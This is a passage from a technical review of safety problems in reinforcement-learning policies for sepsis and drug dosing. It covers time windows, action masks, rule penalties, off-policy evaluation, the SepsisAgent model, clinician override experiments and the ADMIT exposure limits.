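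*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) measured how often this happens with insulin infusions in intensive care. When a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell within one window, shifting reversed their apparent order in more than 70% of cases. Averaging also hid many episodes of low and high glucose, and several insulin decisions often became one.

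They then tested the consequences on 30 virtual patients in the UVA/Padova simulator, modified so that decisions came at irregular intervals. They trained three learning methods on the original timings and on the same data converted to fixed intervals of 10 minutes, two hours and four hours. Every policy trained on four-hour data did worse than the policy that had generated the data, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timings. The usual check, estimating a policy's results from the same records, didn't reveal this. For the policies trained on two-hour and four-hour data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times the actual ones.

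This is strong evidence that the window itself can ruin a policy, but it comes from a simulation of insulin dosing. Decision times in the simulation were also random, whereas doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. For sepsis, the closest comparison is by Sun and Tang, who trained policies with windows of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays. They kept the 25 options and scaled the cut-offs between fluid doses to the length of the window. Policies with different windows would normally be tested differently, so they converted each policy's actions and scored it on data at all four window lengths.

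The scores are estimates, based on past records, of the percentage of patients who would survive under each policy. Under the doctors' actual treatment, 94.1% survived. On hourly data, the more stable of the two training methods gave 95.8% for the one-hour policy, 96.3% for the two-hour policy and 93.3% for the eight-hour policy. The four-hour policy scored highest, at 97.6%, but that estimate was based on much less evidence. On four-hourly data, all four policies scored between 94.4% and 94.9%. Sun and Tang conclude that one-hour and two-hour windows gave the best and most stable results overall.

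The differences are small, and most of the uncertainty ranges overlap. The one-hour policy's range on hourly data, 93.5% to 97.9%, includes the doctors' result. With the other training method, the best window depended on the test data. More importantly, this kind of retrospective scoring was misleading in the insulin experiment, so near-equal scores on four-hourly data don't show that four-hour windows are harmless.

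Shorter windows also make a policy harder to evaluate on past patients. Choosing among the 25 options every hour gives $25^4 = 390{,}625$ possible sequences over four hours, compared with 25 options on the usual four-hour grid, so far fewer past patients will have received the sequence the policy recommends. When Sun and Tang scored the one-hour policy, the effective sample size (roughly, how many patients contributed useful evidence) was 48 on hourly data and 163 on four-hourly data, out of about 2,750 stays in the test set.

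Models can also avoid fixed windows. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original decision times and using methods that account for the gaps between them. The learned simulator in *medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) receives the time since each variable was last measured, which preserves some of the information that averaging removes. This helps it represent the patient's state, but doses still need their own units and limits.

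### A separate value for each drug

Learning 25 values for every patient state is hard when some combinations are rare. Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, learn a value for each treatment and add them:

$$Q(s, a_{\text{fluid}}, a_{\text{vaso}}) = q_1(s, a_{\text{fluid}}) + q_2(s, a_{\text{vaso}})$$

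Here $Q$ is the expected long-term reward of a combination for a patient in state $s$. The network learns ten values instead of 25, five for fluid and five for vasopressor. Even if few patients got a lot of fluid with a little vasopressor, it can estimate the value of that combination from all the patients who got a lot of fluid and all those who got a little vasopressor.

In a simple sepsis simulator with three treatments that were either on or off, the factored method, which adds up a separate value for each treatment, produced better policies than the ordinary method when there were fewer than 5,000 training episodes of randomly chosen treatment. With more data, the ordinary method overtook it, because its estimates kept improving while the error from adding stayed the same. On records of 19,287 real patients, the ordinary method almost never recommended more than 500 mL of fluid. The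 factored method did so more often, as doctors do. Its estimated score was 91.6, against 90.3 for the doctors, but the standard error was 2.1, so the difference is not evidence of better survival.

Adding the drugs' separate values gives the wrong total when the drugs interact. Suppose fluid alone is worth 1 point to a patient and a vasopressor alone is also worth 1. Without an interaction, both together are worth 2. The table below shows two cases in which they are worth less, and the values an additive model would learn if all four treatments (neither, fluid alone, vasopressor alone and both) were equally common.

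| Treatment | True value, mild interaction | Learned value | True value, strong interaction | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Fluid only | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Vasopressor only | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Both | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In the mild case, the learned values are all wrong, but the model still picks the best option, which is to give both treatments. In the strong case, it picks both again, although either treatment alone would be worth more than twice as much. The error is worse when the combination is rare in the data. If hardly any patients got both treatments, the model would learn almost entirely from the single treatments and estimate the combination's value at close to 2.

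Tang and colleagues argue that in sepsis it is reasonable to add a value for the fluid dose to a value for the norepinephrine dose, because fluid increases the blood returning to the heart while norepinephrine mainly tightens the vessels and stimulates the heart muscle. They advise against adding values for drugs that counteract each other. If doctors already know of an interaction, a designer can add a term for it or go back to separate values for each combination. That works for two treatments, but a patient in intensive care may be on a dozen drugs, with some interactions that nobody has described.

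### Choosing an exact dose

A model can also output a dose directly instead of choosing a bin. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did this with records of 6,660 patients, using two-hour windows over the first 24 hours. Their model sets a volume of fluid, doses for three separate classes of vasopressor, and whether to give hydrocortisone, a steroid. Norepinephrine and vasopressin are in different classes, so the model can choose between them, which the 25 options don't allow. But norepinephrine is still combined with phenylephrine, which is roughly a tenth as potent by weight, so a dose for that class is ambiguous unless the interface also specifies the drug or a conversion.

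Extrapolation is a greater danger when the policy chooses exact doses instead of bins. If no patient in the records got more than 1 µg/kg/min, the network can still calculate a value for a dose of 3, but that value is a guess. The policy will favour doses whose values are overestimated, just as a planner favours actions whose benefits a simulator overpredicts. Bins at least limit the policy to categories that doctors have used, though possibly never for a similar patient.

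Wang and colleagues therefore train a second network to imitate the doctors. It proposes several doses that a doctor might give a patient in this state, and the policy may adjust each by up to a fixed amount before choosing the best. If the proposed dose were 0.15 µg/kg/min and the maximum adjustment 0.05, the policy could consider anything from 0.10 to 0.20. It would copy the doctors if it had a single proposal and no adjustment, and it could search every dose again if the adjustment had no limit. A small maximum keeps the policy near familiar doses, but like a quantile, it reflects past practice, including any bad habits.

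In the paper's data, patients generally died less often when their actual doses were close to those the model recommended. The paper presents this as support for the model, but the pattern is at least as likely to arise because dying patients often get unusual doses, which any model trained on typical care would fail to match.

### OVISS and the decision to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, reduced the choice to one yes-or-no decision. Its trained policy decides every hour whether to start vasopressin in a patient already on norepinephrine. Septic shock is sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure that requires a vasopressor. Doctors start with norepinephrine and may add vasopressin, but trials haven't settled when.

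The vasopressin policy was trained on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested on others, with 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals in all. In the three outside datasets, the policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started vasopressin earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min instead of 0.37. When doctors' decisions matched the policy's, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower after adjustment for differences between the patients (odds ratio 0.81, confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney support were about half as high.

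Matching wasn't assigned at random, so the patients may have differed in ways the records don't show. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it were linked to both matching and mortality by a factor of about 1.46. A link that strong is plausible in sepsis. The model had no information on the source of the infection or how soon doctors got it under control, and Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, add that the model lacked data on antibiotics.

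The result was no longer statistically significant when the team used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or gave all parts of the reward equal weight. Murray and colleagues point out that the reward subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, 20 such reductions would offset the penalty for a death. Starting vasopressin usually lets doctors lower the norepinephrine, so this reward may favour vasopressin whether or not it saves lives.

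Murray and colleagues also find the comparison rules too weak. One rule started vasopressin only once norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 µg/kg/min, later than most doctors would. A threshold of 0.25 would have been a fairer test of whether the learned policy adds anything to a simple rule. Randomized trials also give reason for caution. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, a review, reports that the two large ones, VASST and VANISH, found no overall reduction in deaths with vasopressin. In VASST, patients on lower norepinephrine doses did seem to benefit, which fits the OVISS policy's preference for starting early but doesn't prove it right.

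Despite these doubts, the OVISS action space is much easier to check than the 25-option grid, because the only decision is when to start vasopressin. If the drug stays on once started, there are only 25 possible plans for a 24-hour period, since it can start in any of the 24 hours or never. Over the same day, the four-hour grid allows $25^6$, or about 244 million. Doctors can read the OVISS policy as a proposal and disagree with it, and the policy can't cause an overdose by picking an extreme dose, because it doesn't pick doses.

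A narrow choice is also easier to test on patients. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes VASSPR, a randomized trial that assigns hospitals either to add vasopressin when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine or to wait until 0.4. Both groups give vasopressin at a fixed 0.03 units per minute. The trial doesn't test the learned policy, but its result will bear directly on whether starting vasopressin early helps. To test the full grid, researchers would first have to decide what dose "vasopressor 4" means.

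OVISS's narrower action space leaves decisions about fluid, the dose of either vasopressor and when to reduce them to someone else, and mistakes in any of these can harm a patient. Its one action, starting vasopressin, also needs limits because the drug can reduce blood flow to the gut and fingers. A patient who already has poor circulation there may be a bad candidate, however high the policy's score. Because OVISS has only two options, an action mask for such patients only needs to remove "start" and leave the decision to a doctor.

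## Rules against unsafe sepsis doses

The 25-option grid doesn't stop a policy from giving the highest vasopressor dose to a patient whose blood pressure is already high, or no treatment to a patient in shock. Some of the AI Clinician's developers later wrote rules against such choices. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four unsafe scenarios from expert opinion and the literature. They counted how often doctors and the model made each unsafe choice, then retrained the model to avoid those choices.

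| Rule | When it applies | What it forbids | How often doctors did it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | Mean blood pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| High pressure | Mean blood pressure above 95 mmHg | More than 0.65 µg/kg/min of vasopressor | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Low volume | Mean blood pressure at most 55 and central venous pressure at most 5 mmHg | No fluid | 356 of 661 (53.9%) |
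| Overload | Mean blood pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15 mmHg, and over 10 litres more fluid in than out | More than 240 mL of fluid per hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

Central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, is a poor guide to how much fluid a patient needs. Festor and colleagues acknowledge this, but the records held nothing better. There is no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, so they repeated their comparison over a range of cut-offs. The original model made significantly fewer unsafe choices than doctors under every rule except the low-volume one, where the difference was not significant.

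### A penalty of 30 points

The original model's reward depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. Festor and colleagues retrained the model with a 30-point penalty for every recorded decision that broke a rule. They found the size of the penalty by trial and error.

| Who chose | Unsafe choices out of 984,269 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original model | 20,079 | 2.0% |
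| Retrained model | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The retrained model made 12% fewer unsafe choices than the doctors, but only 6% fewer than the original model. The shares look small partly because no rule applies to most patients most of the time. At the roughly 150,000 data points where a rule did apply, doctors made an unsafe choice about 14% of the time and the retrained model 12% to 13%. (The doctors' counts for the four rules add up to exactly 1,000 more than 21,489. Decisions that broke two rules at once could explain this, but so could an arithmetic error.)

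Many unsafe choices remain partly because a large enough predicted benefit outweighs the penalty. The original AI Clinician scored survival as +100 and death as −100, so each percentage point of survival was worth 2 points. If the retrained model kept this scale, the 30-point penalty was equivalent to 15 percentage points of survival. Suppose the model estimates that a patient with a blood pressure of 52 mmHg has an 80% chance of surviving without treatment and a 60% chance on a low vasopressor dose. No treatment scores 60 − 30 = 30 and the vasopressor scores 20, so the model still recommends no treatment. Hospital records can easily produce such misleading estimates, because the patients whose low pressure went untreated tended to be less sick.

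Grouping patients into broad states probably weakens the penalty further. The AI Clinician recommends one treatment for everyone in each of its 750 states. If only 10% of the data points in a state have a pressure below 55, the average penalty for withholding treatment there is 3 points instead of 30. The model may then recommend no treatment for everyone in the state, including those with dangerously low pressure.

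In some states, the model may have no safe option. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) explains that the original model was limited to treatments that doctors gave fairly often. Liu and colleagues describe the same restriction in their sepsis policy, which can't recommend a vasopressor in a state where no patient received one, whatever penalty is applied. The records also include some dying patients whose low blood pressure doctors chose not to treat, although Festor and colleagues tried to exclude them. Festor and colleagues did not measure how much any of these causes contributed.

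The estimated value of the policy fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining, compared with 0 for the doctors. Festor and colleagues conclude that the model became safer without losing much performance. But on the original scale, 99.5 would mean that almost everyone survived, and 0 that half of the doctors' patients died. Komorowski and colleagues report a death rate of 22.5% in the AI Clinician's data. The values are not believable as survival estimates, so they are weak evidence that the penalty did no harm.

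Some newer designs penalise or limit measures of the patient's condition instead of capping the dose. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises mean blood pressure above 85 mmHg, with the penalty rising from 0.5 at 90 to 1 at 95 and a maximum of 2 at 105. The penalty is meant to discourage too much vasopressor, but it depends only on blood pressure, so a patient with naturally high pressure and no vasopressor incurs the same penalty. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) sets a safety limit of 8.5 mmol/L on lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. *A Unified Benchmark* starts penalising lactate at 2 mmol/L. Sicker patients are more likely to exceed such limits whatever treatment they get.

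### Removing options from the grid

An action mask removes an unsafe option, however high its estimated value. In the example above, the mask would remove "no treatment" and leave the low vasopressor dose. The mask can also use the patient's exact blood pressure, even if the policy works with coarse states. It has to apply during training as well, because otherwise the model's value estimates assume that unsafe options will be available later.

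Festor and colleagues did not test a mask, but its effect on the grid is easy to work out. They call doses above 0.65 µg/kg/min and 240 mL per hour the "maximum" doses, which suggests that these thresholds are the lower edges of their top bins. If bins 0 and 1 for fluid together cover everything up to 20 mL per hour, the rules remove these cells:

| Rule | Cells removed | Number out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
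| Low pressure | Vasopressor 0 with fluid 0 or 1 | 2 |
| High pressure | Vasopressor 4 with any fluid | 5 |
| Low volume | Fluid 0 with any vasopressor | 5 |
| Overload | Fluid 4 with any vasopressor | 5 |

The rules remove at most nine cells at once, when a patient has both high pressure and fluid overload, so at least 16 options always remain.

The mask fits less neatly on a grid with different dose cutoffs. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) follows the AI Clinician's method but divides hourly doses into ranges. The table below compares its grid with the one Sun and Tang used.

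| Threshold | Sun and Tang's grid | Hourly grid |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mL of fluid per hour | Inside bin 1 (under 125 mL/h) | Upper edge of bin 1 |
| 240 mL of fluid per hour | Inside bin 2 (125 to under 250 mL/h) | Inside bin 4 (over 214 mL/h) |
| 0.65 µg/kg/min of vasopressor | Inside bin 4 (0.45 or more) | Inside bin 4 (over 0.313) |

When a threshold falls inside a dose bin, the designer has to either block some permitted doses or allow some forbidden ones. For a patient with high blood pressure, removing Sun and Tang's top vasopressor bin also rules out 0.5 µg/kg/min, which Festor's rule permits, while keeping it allows any dose above 0.45 µg/kg/min. In the data from *Reinforcement Learning For Sepsis Treatment* (Huang, Cao and Rahmani, 2022), that bin extended to 189 µg/kg/min, about 290 times the threshold.

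Blocking too much matters more under the low-pressure rule. In Sun and Tang's grid, fluid bin 1 runs from just above zero to almost 500 mL over four hours. If the mask removes this bin, a patient with low pressure must get either a vasopressor or at least 500 mL of fluid. That much fluid could be dangerous for someone with a failing heart. It would be better to add a bin edge at each threshold and retrain the model, or to use exact doses and check each one against the limit.

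The low-pressure rule removes only two cells, no vasopressor with no fluid and no vasopressor with little fluid, but doctors choose them often. They accounted for 48% of all recorded choices in the hourly data from *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, mostly in patients whose pressure was presumably acceptable. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* found that doctors gave no vasopressor about 85% of the time.

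This conflicts with the AI Clinician's other restriction, which removes treatments that doctors rarely gave. Suppose that in one patient state, doctors gave no treatment 97% of the time and a low vasopressor dose 3% of the time. A filter that removes anything below 5% leaves only "no treatment". If the patient's pressure is below 55, the safety mask removes that too, and the policy has nothing to recommend. The system should then hand the decision to a doctor instead of relaxing one of the filters without notice. The data filter is also weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. Komorowski and colleagues report that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of past choices matched the model's recommendation. In the other 237, nearly a third of the states, the model recommended a treatment that doctors chose at most 5% of the time.

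A mask blocks only the actions its designers have listed. The 2025 workshop paper *Natural Language Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision-Making in Virtual Patient Simulations* used a mask to limit a policy to feasible clinical actions for virtual patients. The policy took 75% of the actions each case called for and avoided over 96% of the harmful ones. Some harmful actions got through, presumably because a harmful action can still be feasible. When the researchers used a cautious checklist strategy that favoured completeness over efficiency, safety dropped in cases with elderly patients.

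### When doctors break the rule

If doctors broke the low-pressure rule in 53.7% of the cases where it applied, either much of the care was unsafe or the rule is often wrong. A mask enforcing the rule would protect patients in the first case but force treatment on people who didn't need it in the second.

Festor and colleagues trained a second model to predict which patients would go untreated, and found that these patients tended to have less organ failure, lower lactate and no sedation. Doctors may therefore have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise doing well. Many specialists also doubt that one blood-pressure target suits everyone, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Komorowski and colleagues note that randomized trials found no difference in deaths between targets. But those trials compared targets of about 60 mmHg and above, so they don't show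 that leaving a patient at 50 is safe.

Some of the violations may not reflect real treatment decisions. If a patient's blood pressure fell near the end of a time window and a nurse started norepinephrine ten minutes later, the drug would appear in the next window and the patient would look untreated in the first. A displaced pressure sensor can also give a low reading when the patient's blood pressure is normal.

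On the other hand, a pressure below 55 can deprive the kidneys and heart of blood, and doctors on busy wards do miss things. Festor and colleagues think most of the unsafe choices came from time pressure, limited resources or other factors missing from the data. They did not compare how patients fared after safe and unsafe choices, and the comparison would be hard to interpret because the untreated patients were already healthier. To estimate how many of the 15,630 cases were mistakes, someone would have to review a sample of them with the doctors' notes.

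Until then, the low-pressure rule suits a soft limit better, one that prompts the doctor for a reason, like the middle level of the Shanghai prescribing software. The high-pressure rule is a stronger candidate for a hard limit because doctors broke it only 2.5% of the time, but it needs exceptions. After some kinds of brain haemorrhage, doctors deliberately raise blood pressure with vasopressors to keep blood flowing through narrowed arteries.

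### Limits learned from doctors' records

A program can also infer limits from what doctors do, without anyone writing down a threshold. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, turned to this approach after a fixed rule failed. The rule counted a violation whenever a policy gave more than 2,000 mL of fluid in four hours or more than 1 µg/kg/min of vasopressor. The resulting policy avoided overdoses by giving practically no vasopressor, never more than 0.0011 µg/kg/min.

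Their alternative has three steps. First, a model learns from hospital records to generate treatment sequences. The researchers set its target reward higher than the doctors achieved, which pushes it towards extreme treatments, and label the generated sequences as violations. Next, a second network learns to give low penalties to the doctors' real sequences and high penalties to the generated ones. The penalties depend on the patient's history as well as the current state, so the same dose can be penalised differently for two patients. Finally, the policy learns to maximise its reward while keeping the total penalty under a limit.

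An earlier policy with no safety cost recommended more than 0.75 µg/kg/min of vasopressor in 7.4% of cases, compared with 2.3% for doctors. The new policy, which has a learned safety cost, never recommended a dose that high. Fang and colleagues say it isn't overly cautious, but its highest dose was 0.11 µg/kg/min, near the bottom of the 0.1 to 0.2 range they give as typical. A patient in deep shock who needs 0.4 would get at most about a quarter of that.

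That maximum is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. The policy's doses differed from the doctors' by 1.13 µg/kg/min (root mean square), while giving no vasopressor produced a difference of 0.32. If the policy's doses never exceeded 0.11, they could differ from the doctors' by at most 0.43 (0.32 + 0.11) on the same patients and in the same units. The maximum and the 1.13 figure therefore probably come from different data or scales.

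The method also assumes that the doctors' decisions were optimal, which Fang and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic. A cost learned from the records that Festor and colleagues studied could treat leaving very low blood pressure untreated as normal, because doctors did so more than half the time. A learned cost is also harder for a pharmacist to check, because she can dispute a limit of 0.65, but a network that assigns a cost to a whole treatment history has no explicit limit for her to correct.

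### SepsisAgent

SepsisAgent, the language-model agent that Wu and colleagues published in May 2026, combines a simulator with written guidelines. At each four-hour step, the agent proposes up to three combinations of fluid and vasopressor from the 25-option grid. The simulator predicts the patient's vital signs, laboratory values and urine output four hours later under each one. The agent can then test more combinations or issue the prescription. The simulator calculates a spread for each prediction, but the agent receives only the average, so it can't tell how uncertain the prediction is.

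In an example published by Wu and colleagues, a 76-year-old man has a mean blood pressure of 70 mmHg, slightly raised lactate and good urine output. The agent tests low, medium and very high fluid, all without a vasopressor. The simulator predicts 56 mL of urine over four hours with low fluid, 1,719 mL with medium and 679 mL with very high. It also predicts that his platelet count will fall from 151 to 59 with low fluid but rise with either larger volume. These effects are implausible, but the agent still uses the simulator's predictions and picks very high fluid because it has the best predicted lactate and blood pressure.

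The man's oxygen saturation was only 91% on pure oxygen, which would make many doctors wary of giving so much fluid. After the prescription, his updated record lists a liver enzyme at −10.7 units per litre, which is impossible. A simple range check would have caught the negative value but not the strange urine predictions.

Simulator access alone increased overdosing in all three general-purpose models that Wu and colleagues tested, but adding guideline text reduced overdosing to below its original level. The researchers therefore trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, in three stages. It first learned to predict deterioration and to reason from the guidelines, using about 100,000 examples written by GPT-4.1. It then imitated about 1,000 examples of simulator use that each ended in the doctor's actual choice. Finally, it practised on simulated patients and received rewards.

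| Version | Follows guidelines | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.0% | 2.75% |
| After guideline reasoning | 88.0% | 1.09% |
| After imitation | 96.9% | 0.51% |
| After practice in the simulator | 98.0% | 0.22% |
| Doctors | 94.8% | 0.54% |

Almost nine-tenths of the fall in unsafe choices came before the agent started training in the simulator, so most of the safety gain seems to come from learning guidelines and copying doctors.

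In the last stage, the guidelines were a soft limit. The agent gained 15 points if the simulated patient survived, and lost 15 for a death and 10 for breaking the guidelines. Wu and colleagues then divided the total by 10 and raised any score below −2 to −2. Ignoring the smaller rewards along the way, a death scored −1.5 and a death with a violation scored −2 instead of −2.5, so the cut-off halved the penalty for breaking the guidelines when the patient died.

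The trained agent overdosed in 0.14% of its choices on the 725 test episodes, compared with 0.19% for doctors. At about 12 decisions per episode, that is roughly 12 overdoses against 16, and the difference is too small to show that the agent is safer than doctors. The untrained model overdosed in 2.13% of its choices, and the trained agent's improvement over it is much too large to be chance.

"Overdosing" also has a narrow meaning here, because Wu and colleagues used only Festor's low-pressure and high-pressure rules, expressed as grid levels. Too much fluid never counts as an overdose, so the very high fluid dose in the example counts as safe. Wu and colleagues kept the two rules out of the training, but the agent trained on guidelines that also call for a vasopressor when pressure stays low after fluid. The test of underdosing is therefore not fully independent of the training.

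### What off-policy evaluation cannot show

SepsisAgent has never treated a patient. Its estimated benefit comes from off-policy evaluation, which uses records of what doctors did to estimate how another policy would have performed. A common method gives each past patient $i$ a weight $\rho_i$ and averages their outcomes $G_i$:

$$\hat{V} = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i G_i}{\sum_i \rho_i}, \qquad \rho_i = \prod_t \frac{\text{probability that the new policy picks the recorded treatment at step } t}{\text{probability that doctors pick it}}$$

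If doctors choose a treatment half the time and the new policy always chooses it, the patient's weight doubles at that step. If the new policy would never choose it, the weight becomes zero and the patient no longer counts. A policy that picks one option at each step and agrees with the doctors 60% of the time would match a patient's whole 12-step record with a probability of $0.6^{12}$, or about 0.2%. At that rate, only one or two of 725 patients would count.

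The patients who remain may also be unusual. Critics of the AI Clinician found that a policy of never giving either drug usually scored better than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues explain that the method had discarded everyone who received a drug, leaving only the healthiest patients. They argue that this bias didn't produce the AI Clinician's high score, because the model recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. This is a fair reply to that objection, but the score still depends on patients whose doctors happened to treat them as the model recommends, and these patients may differ from others in unrecorded ways.

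The SepsisAgent results are also implausibly good. On one of the three estimates that Wu and colleagues report, the doctors score 5.06 and the agent 10.01. Survival earns 15 points and death −15, so ignoring the smaller rewards, these scores correspond to survival rates of about 67% and 83%. The first matches the actual survival rate in the data. The second would mean that changing only fluid and vasopressor doses halved deaths. Trials of blood-pressure targets, which also change how much of these treatments patients get, have found no effect on deaths.

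The three estimates sometimes disagree on whether a change helps. When Gemini-3-Flash got access to the simulator, one estimate fell from 8.17 to 4.05 while another rose from 9.09 to 10.01. Wu and colleagues also tested their agent on 2,862 patients from an older database, but that database comes from the same Boston hospital, so the result doesn't show that the agent would work at other hospitals.

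Estimates of this kind can't show what happens after a dose that doctors never gave to similar patients. Only an experiment with doctors can show what they will do with a recommendation.

### Doctors as the last check

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, ran such an experiment in a mock intensive-care room with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 doctors saw six patients with sepsis, chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, and then saw an AI recommendation. The researchers had written the six recommendations, four of them safe and two unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. The doctors then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

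The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% given for unsafe recommendations in the study's abstract also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the treatment. The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at the explanations or go back to the patient's chart to find out what was wrong.

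The usefulness of this check depends on how often the AI is wrong. If 2% of recommendations are unsafe, as in the 2022 study, 10,000 recommendations include 200 unsafe ones. Doctors who behave as they did in the experiment would stop 166 of these and let 34 through. They would also stop about 2,840 of the 9,800 safe ones, so about 94% of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. A mask that removed the extreme doses first would leave fewer unsafe ones for doctors to catch.

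Doctors might catch fewer unsafe recommendations on a real ward. In the experiment, a third of the recommendations were unsafe, the unsafe doses were extreme enough for most specialists to reject, and nobody was in a hurry. The doctors also knew that no one had yet tested the system on current patients. A doctor who has seen hundreds of sensible recommendations in a row may check the next one less carefully, as happens with medication alerts.

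Colleagues can also persuade doctors to accept unsafe treatment. After one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Most doctors did not change their minds, but two junior doctors who had stopped an unsafe treatment then allowed it.

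## ADMIT and a limit on drug exposure

The sepsis rules mostly apply to one dose at a time. A limit on drug exposure, the amount of drug still in the body from current and earlier doses, has to account for the whole treatment history. An insulin pump does something similar when it subtracts insulin on board from a new bolus. Han, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Admissible Diffusion for Multimodal Interventional Trajectories*, build such a limit into a learned simulator called ADMIT. It generates a patient's course under a treatment plan and can apply declared limits to each part before generating the next.

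### How repeated doses add up

*Upholding or Breaking the Law of Superposition in Pharmacokinetics* (Yousef, Yáñez and colleagues, 2024) explains accumulation with an invented drug injected every eight hours. Each dose adds 20 mg per litre to the blood concentration, and the body removes half of the drug every four hours. A quarter of the first dose is therefore left when the second is given, and the concentration reaches 20 + 5 = 25 mg per litre. After the third dose it is 26.25. The increases shrink because the body removes more drug per hour when the concentration is higher. The concentration after each dose levels off at the single-dose value times 1/(1 − fraction remaining), here 20 × 1.33, or about 26.7 mg per litre.

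ADMIT calculates exposure with the same rule, one time step after another:

$$C_{t+1} = \lambda C_t + A_t$$

Here $C$ is the exposure, $A$ is the dose and $\lambda$ is the fraction of drug that the body retains from one step to the next. In the tumour simulator that Han and colleagues use, $\lambda$ is about 0.78.

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from the paper's experiments. Suppose a patient gets a dose of 1 at every step, which is within the single-dose maximum, and exposure must not exceed 3. Exposure after each of the first five doses is 1, 1.78, 2.39, 2.86 and 3.23, so the fifth dose breaks the exposure limit. If the doses continue, exposure approaches 1/(1 − 0.78), or about 4.5. The largest constant dose that never breaks the limit is 3 × 0.22 = 0.66.

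The calculation depends heavily on $\lambda$. If a patient retains 90% per step instead of 78%, their exposure passes the limit at the fourth dose and approaches 10. No single value of $\lambda$ is right for some drugs. Yousef and colleagues give the example of phenytoin, the drug in the fatal tenfold overdose described earlier. The body's capacity to clear phenytoin runs out as the concentration rises, so the fraction retained grows with each dose and a fixed $\lambda$ would underestimate the build-up.

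### How ADMIT generates a patient's course

ADMIT first compresses a patient's record, which can combine several kinds of irregularly timed measurements, into 16 numbers called the latent state. A diffusion model, which has learned to remove random noise from data, then generates the next few states. It starts with pure noise and removes it gradually, guided by the patient's history and the planned doses, until a plausible change in the patient's state remains. ADMIT adds the new states to the history and repeats the process to generate the next block. Decoders turn the latent states back into measurements such as tumour volume. Repeating the simulation with new noise gives another possible course under the same plan.

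Drug exposure can enter this process as an input, which gives the model the amount of drug in the body, or as a limit on what happens next. Han and colleagues describe enforcing a limit either by state projection, which changes the simulated patient, or by an action gate, which changes the dose.

### State projection

With state projection, the model generates a state, a decoder reads the exposure from it, and a correction changes the state if the exposure is too high:

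$$z \leftarrow z - \frac{[\hat{C}(z) - C_{\max}]_+}{\lVert \nabla \hat{C}(z) \rVert^2 + \varepsilon}\, \nabla \hat{C}(z)$$

Here $z$ is the latent state, $\hat{C}(z)$ is the exposure that the decoder computes from it, and $C_{\max}$ is the limit. The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero, so a state below the limit does not change. The gradient $\nabla \hat{C}(z)$ shows how much the exposure rises when each number in $z$ rises slightly, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the exposure is above the limit, the correction moves the state in the direction in which exposure falls fastest, about as far as it takes to remove the excess.

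In an invented example, the latent state has two numbers, 1.2 and 0.8, the decoder calculates exposure as twice the first plus the second, and the exposure limit is 3. The exposure is 3.2, which is 0.2 over the limit. The gradient is (2, 1) and its squared length is 5, so the correction subtracts 0.2/5 = 0.04 times the gradient. The new state is 1.12 and 0.76, and its exposure is 3. A real decoder is a neural network whose gradient varies with the latent state, so one correction may not reduce exposure enough. ADMIT therefore repeats the correction a few times, but Han and colleagues warn that violations can remain.

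The latent state also describes everything else about the patient. Suppose a second decoder computes the tumour volume as ten times the first number. The correction then lowers the decoded volume from 12 to 11.2 cubic centimetres, even though no treatment shrank the tumour.

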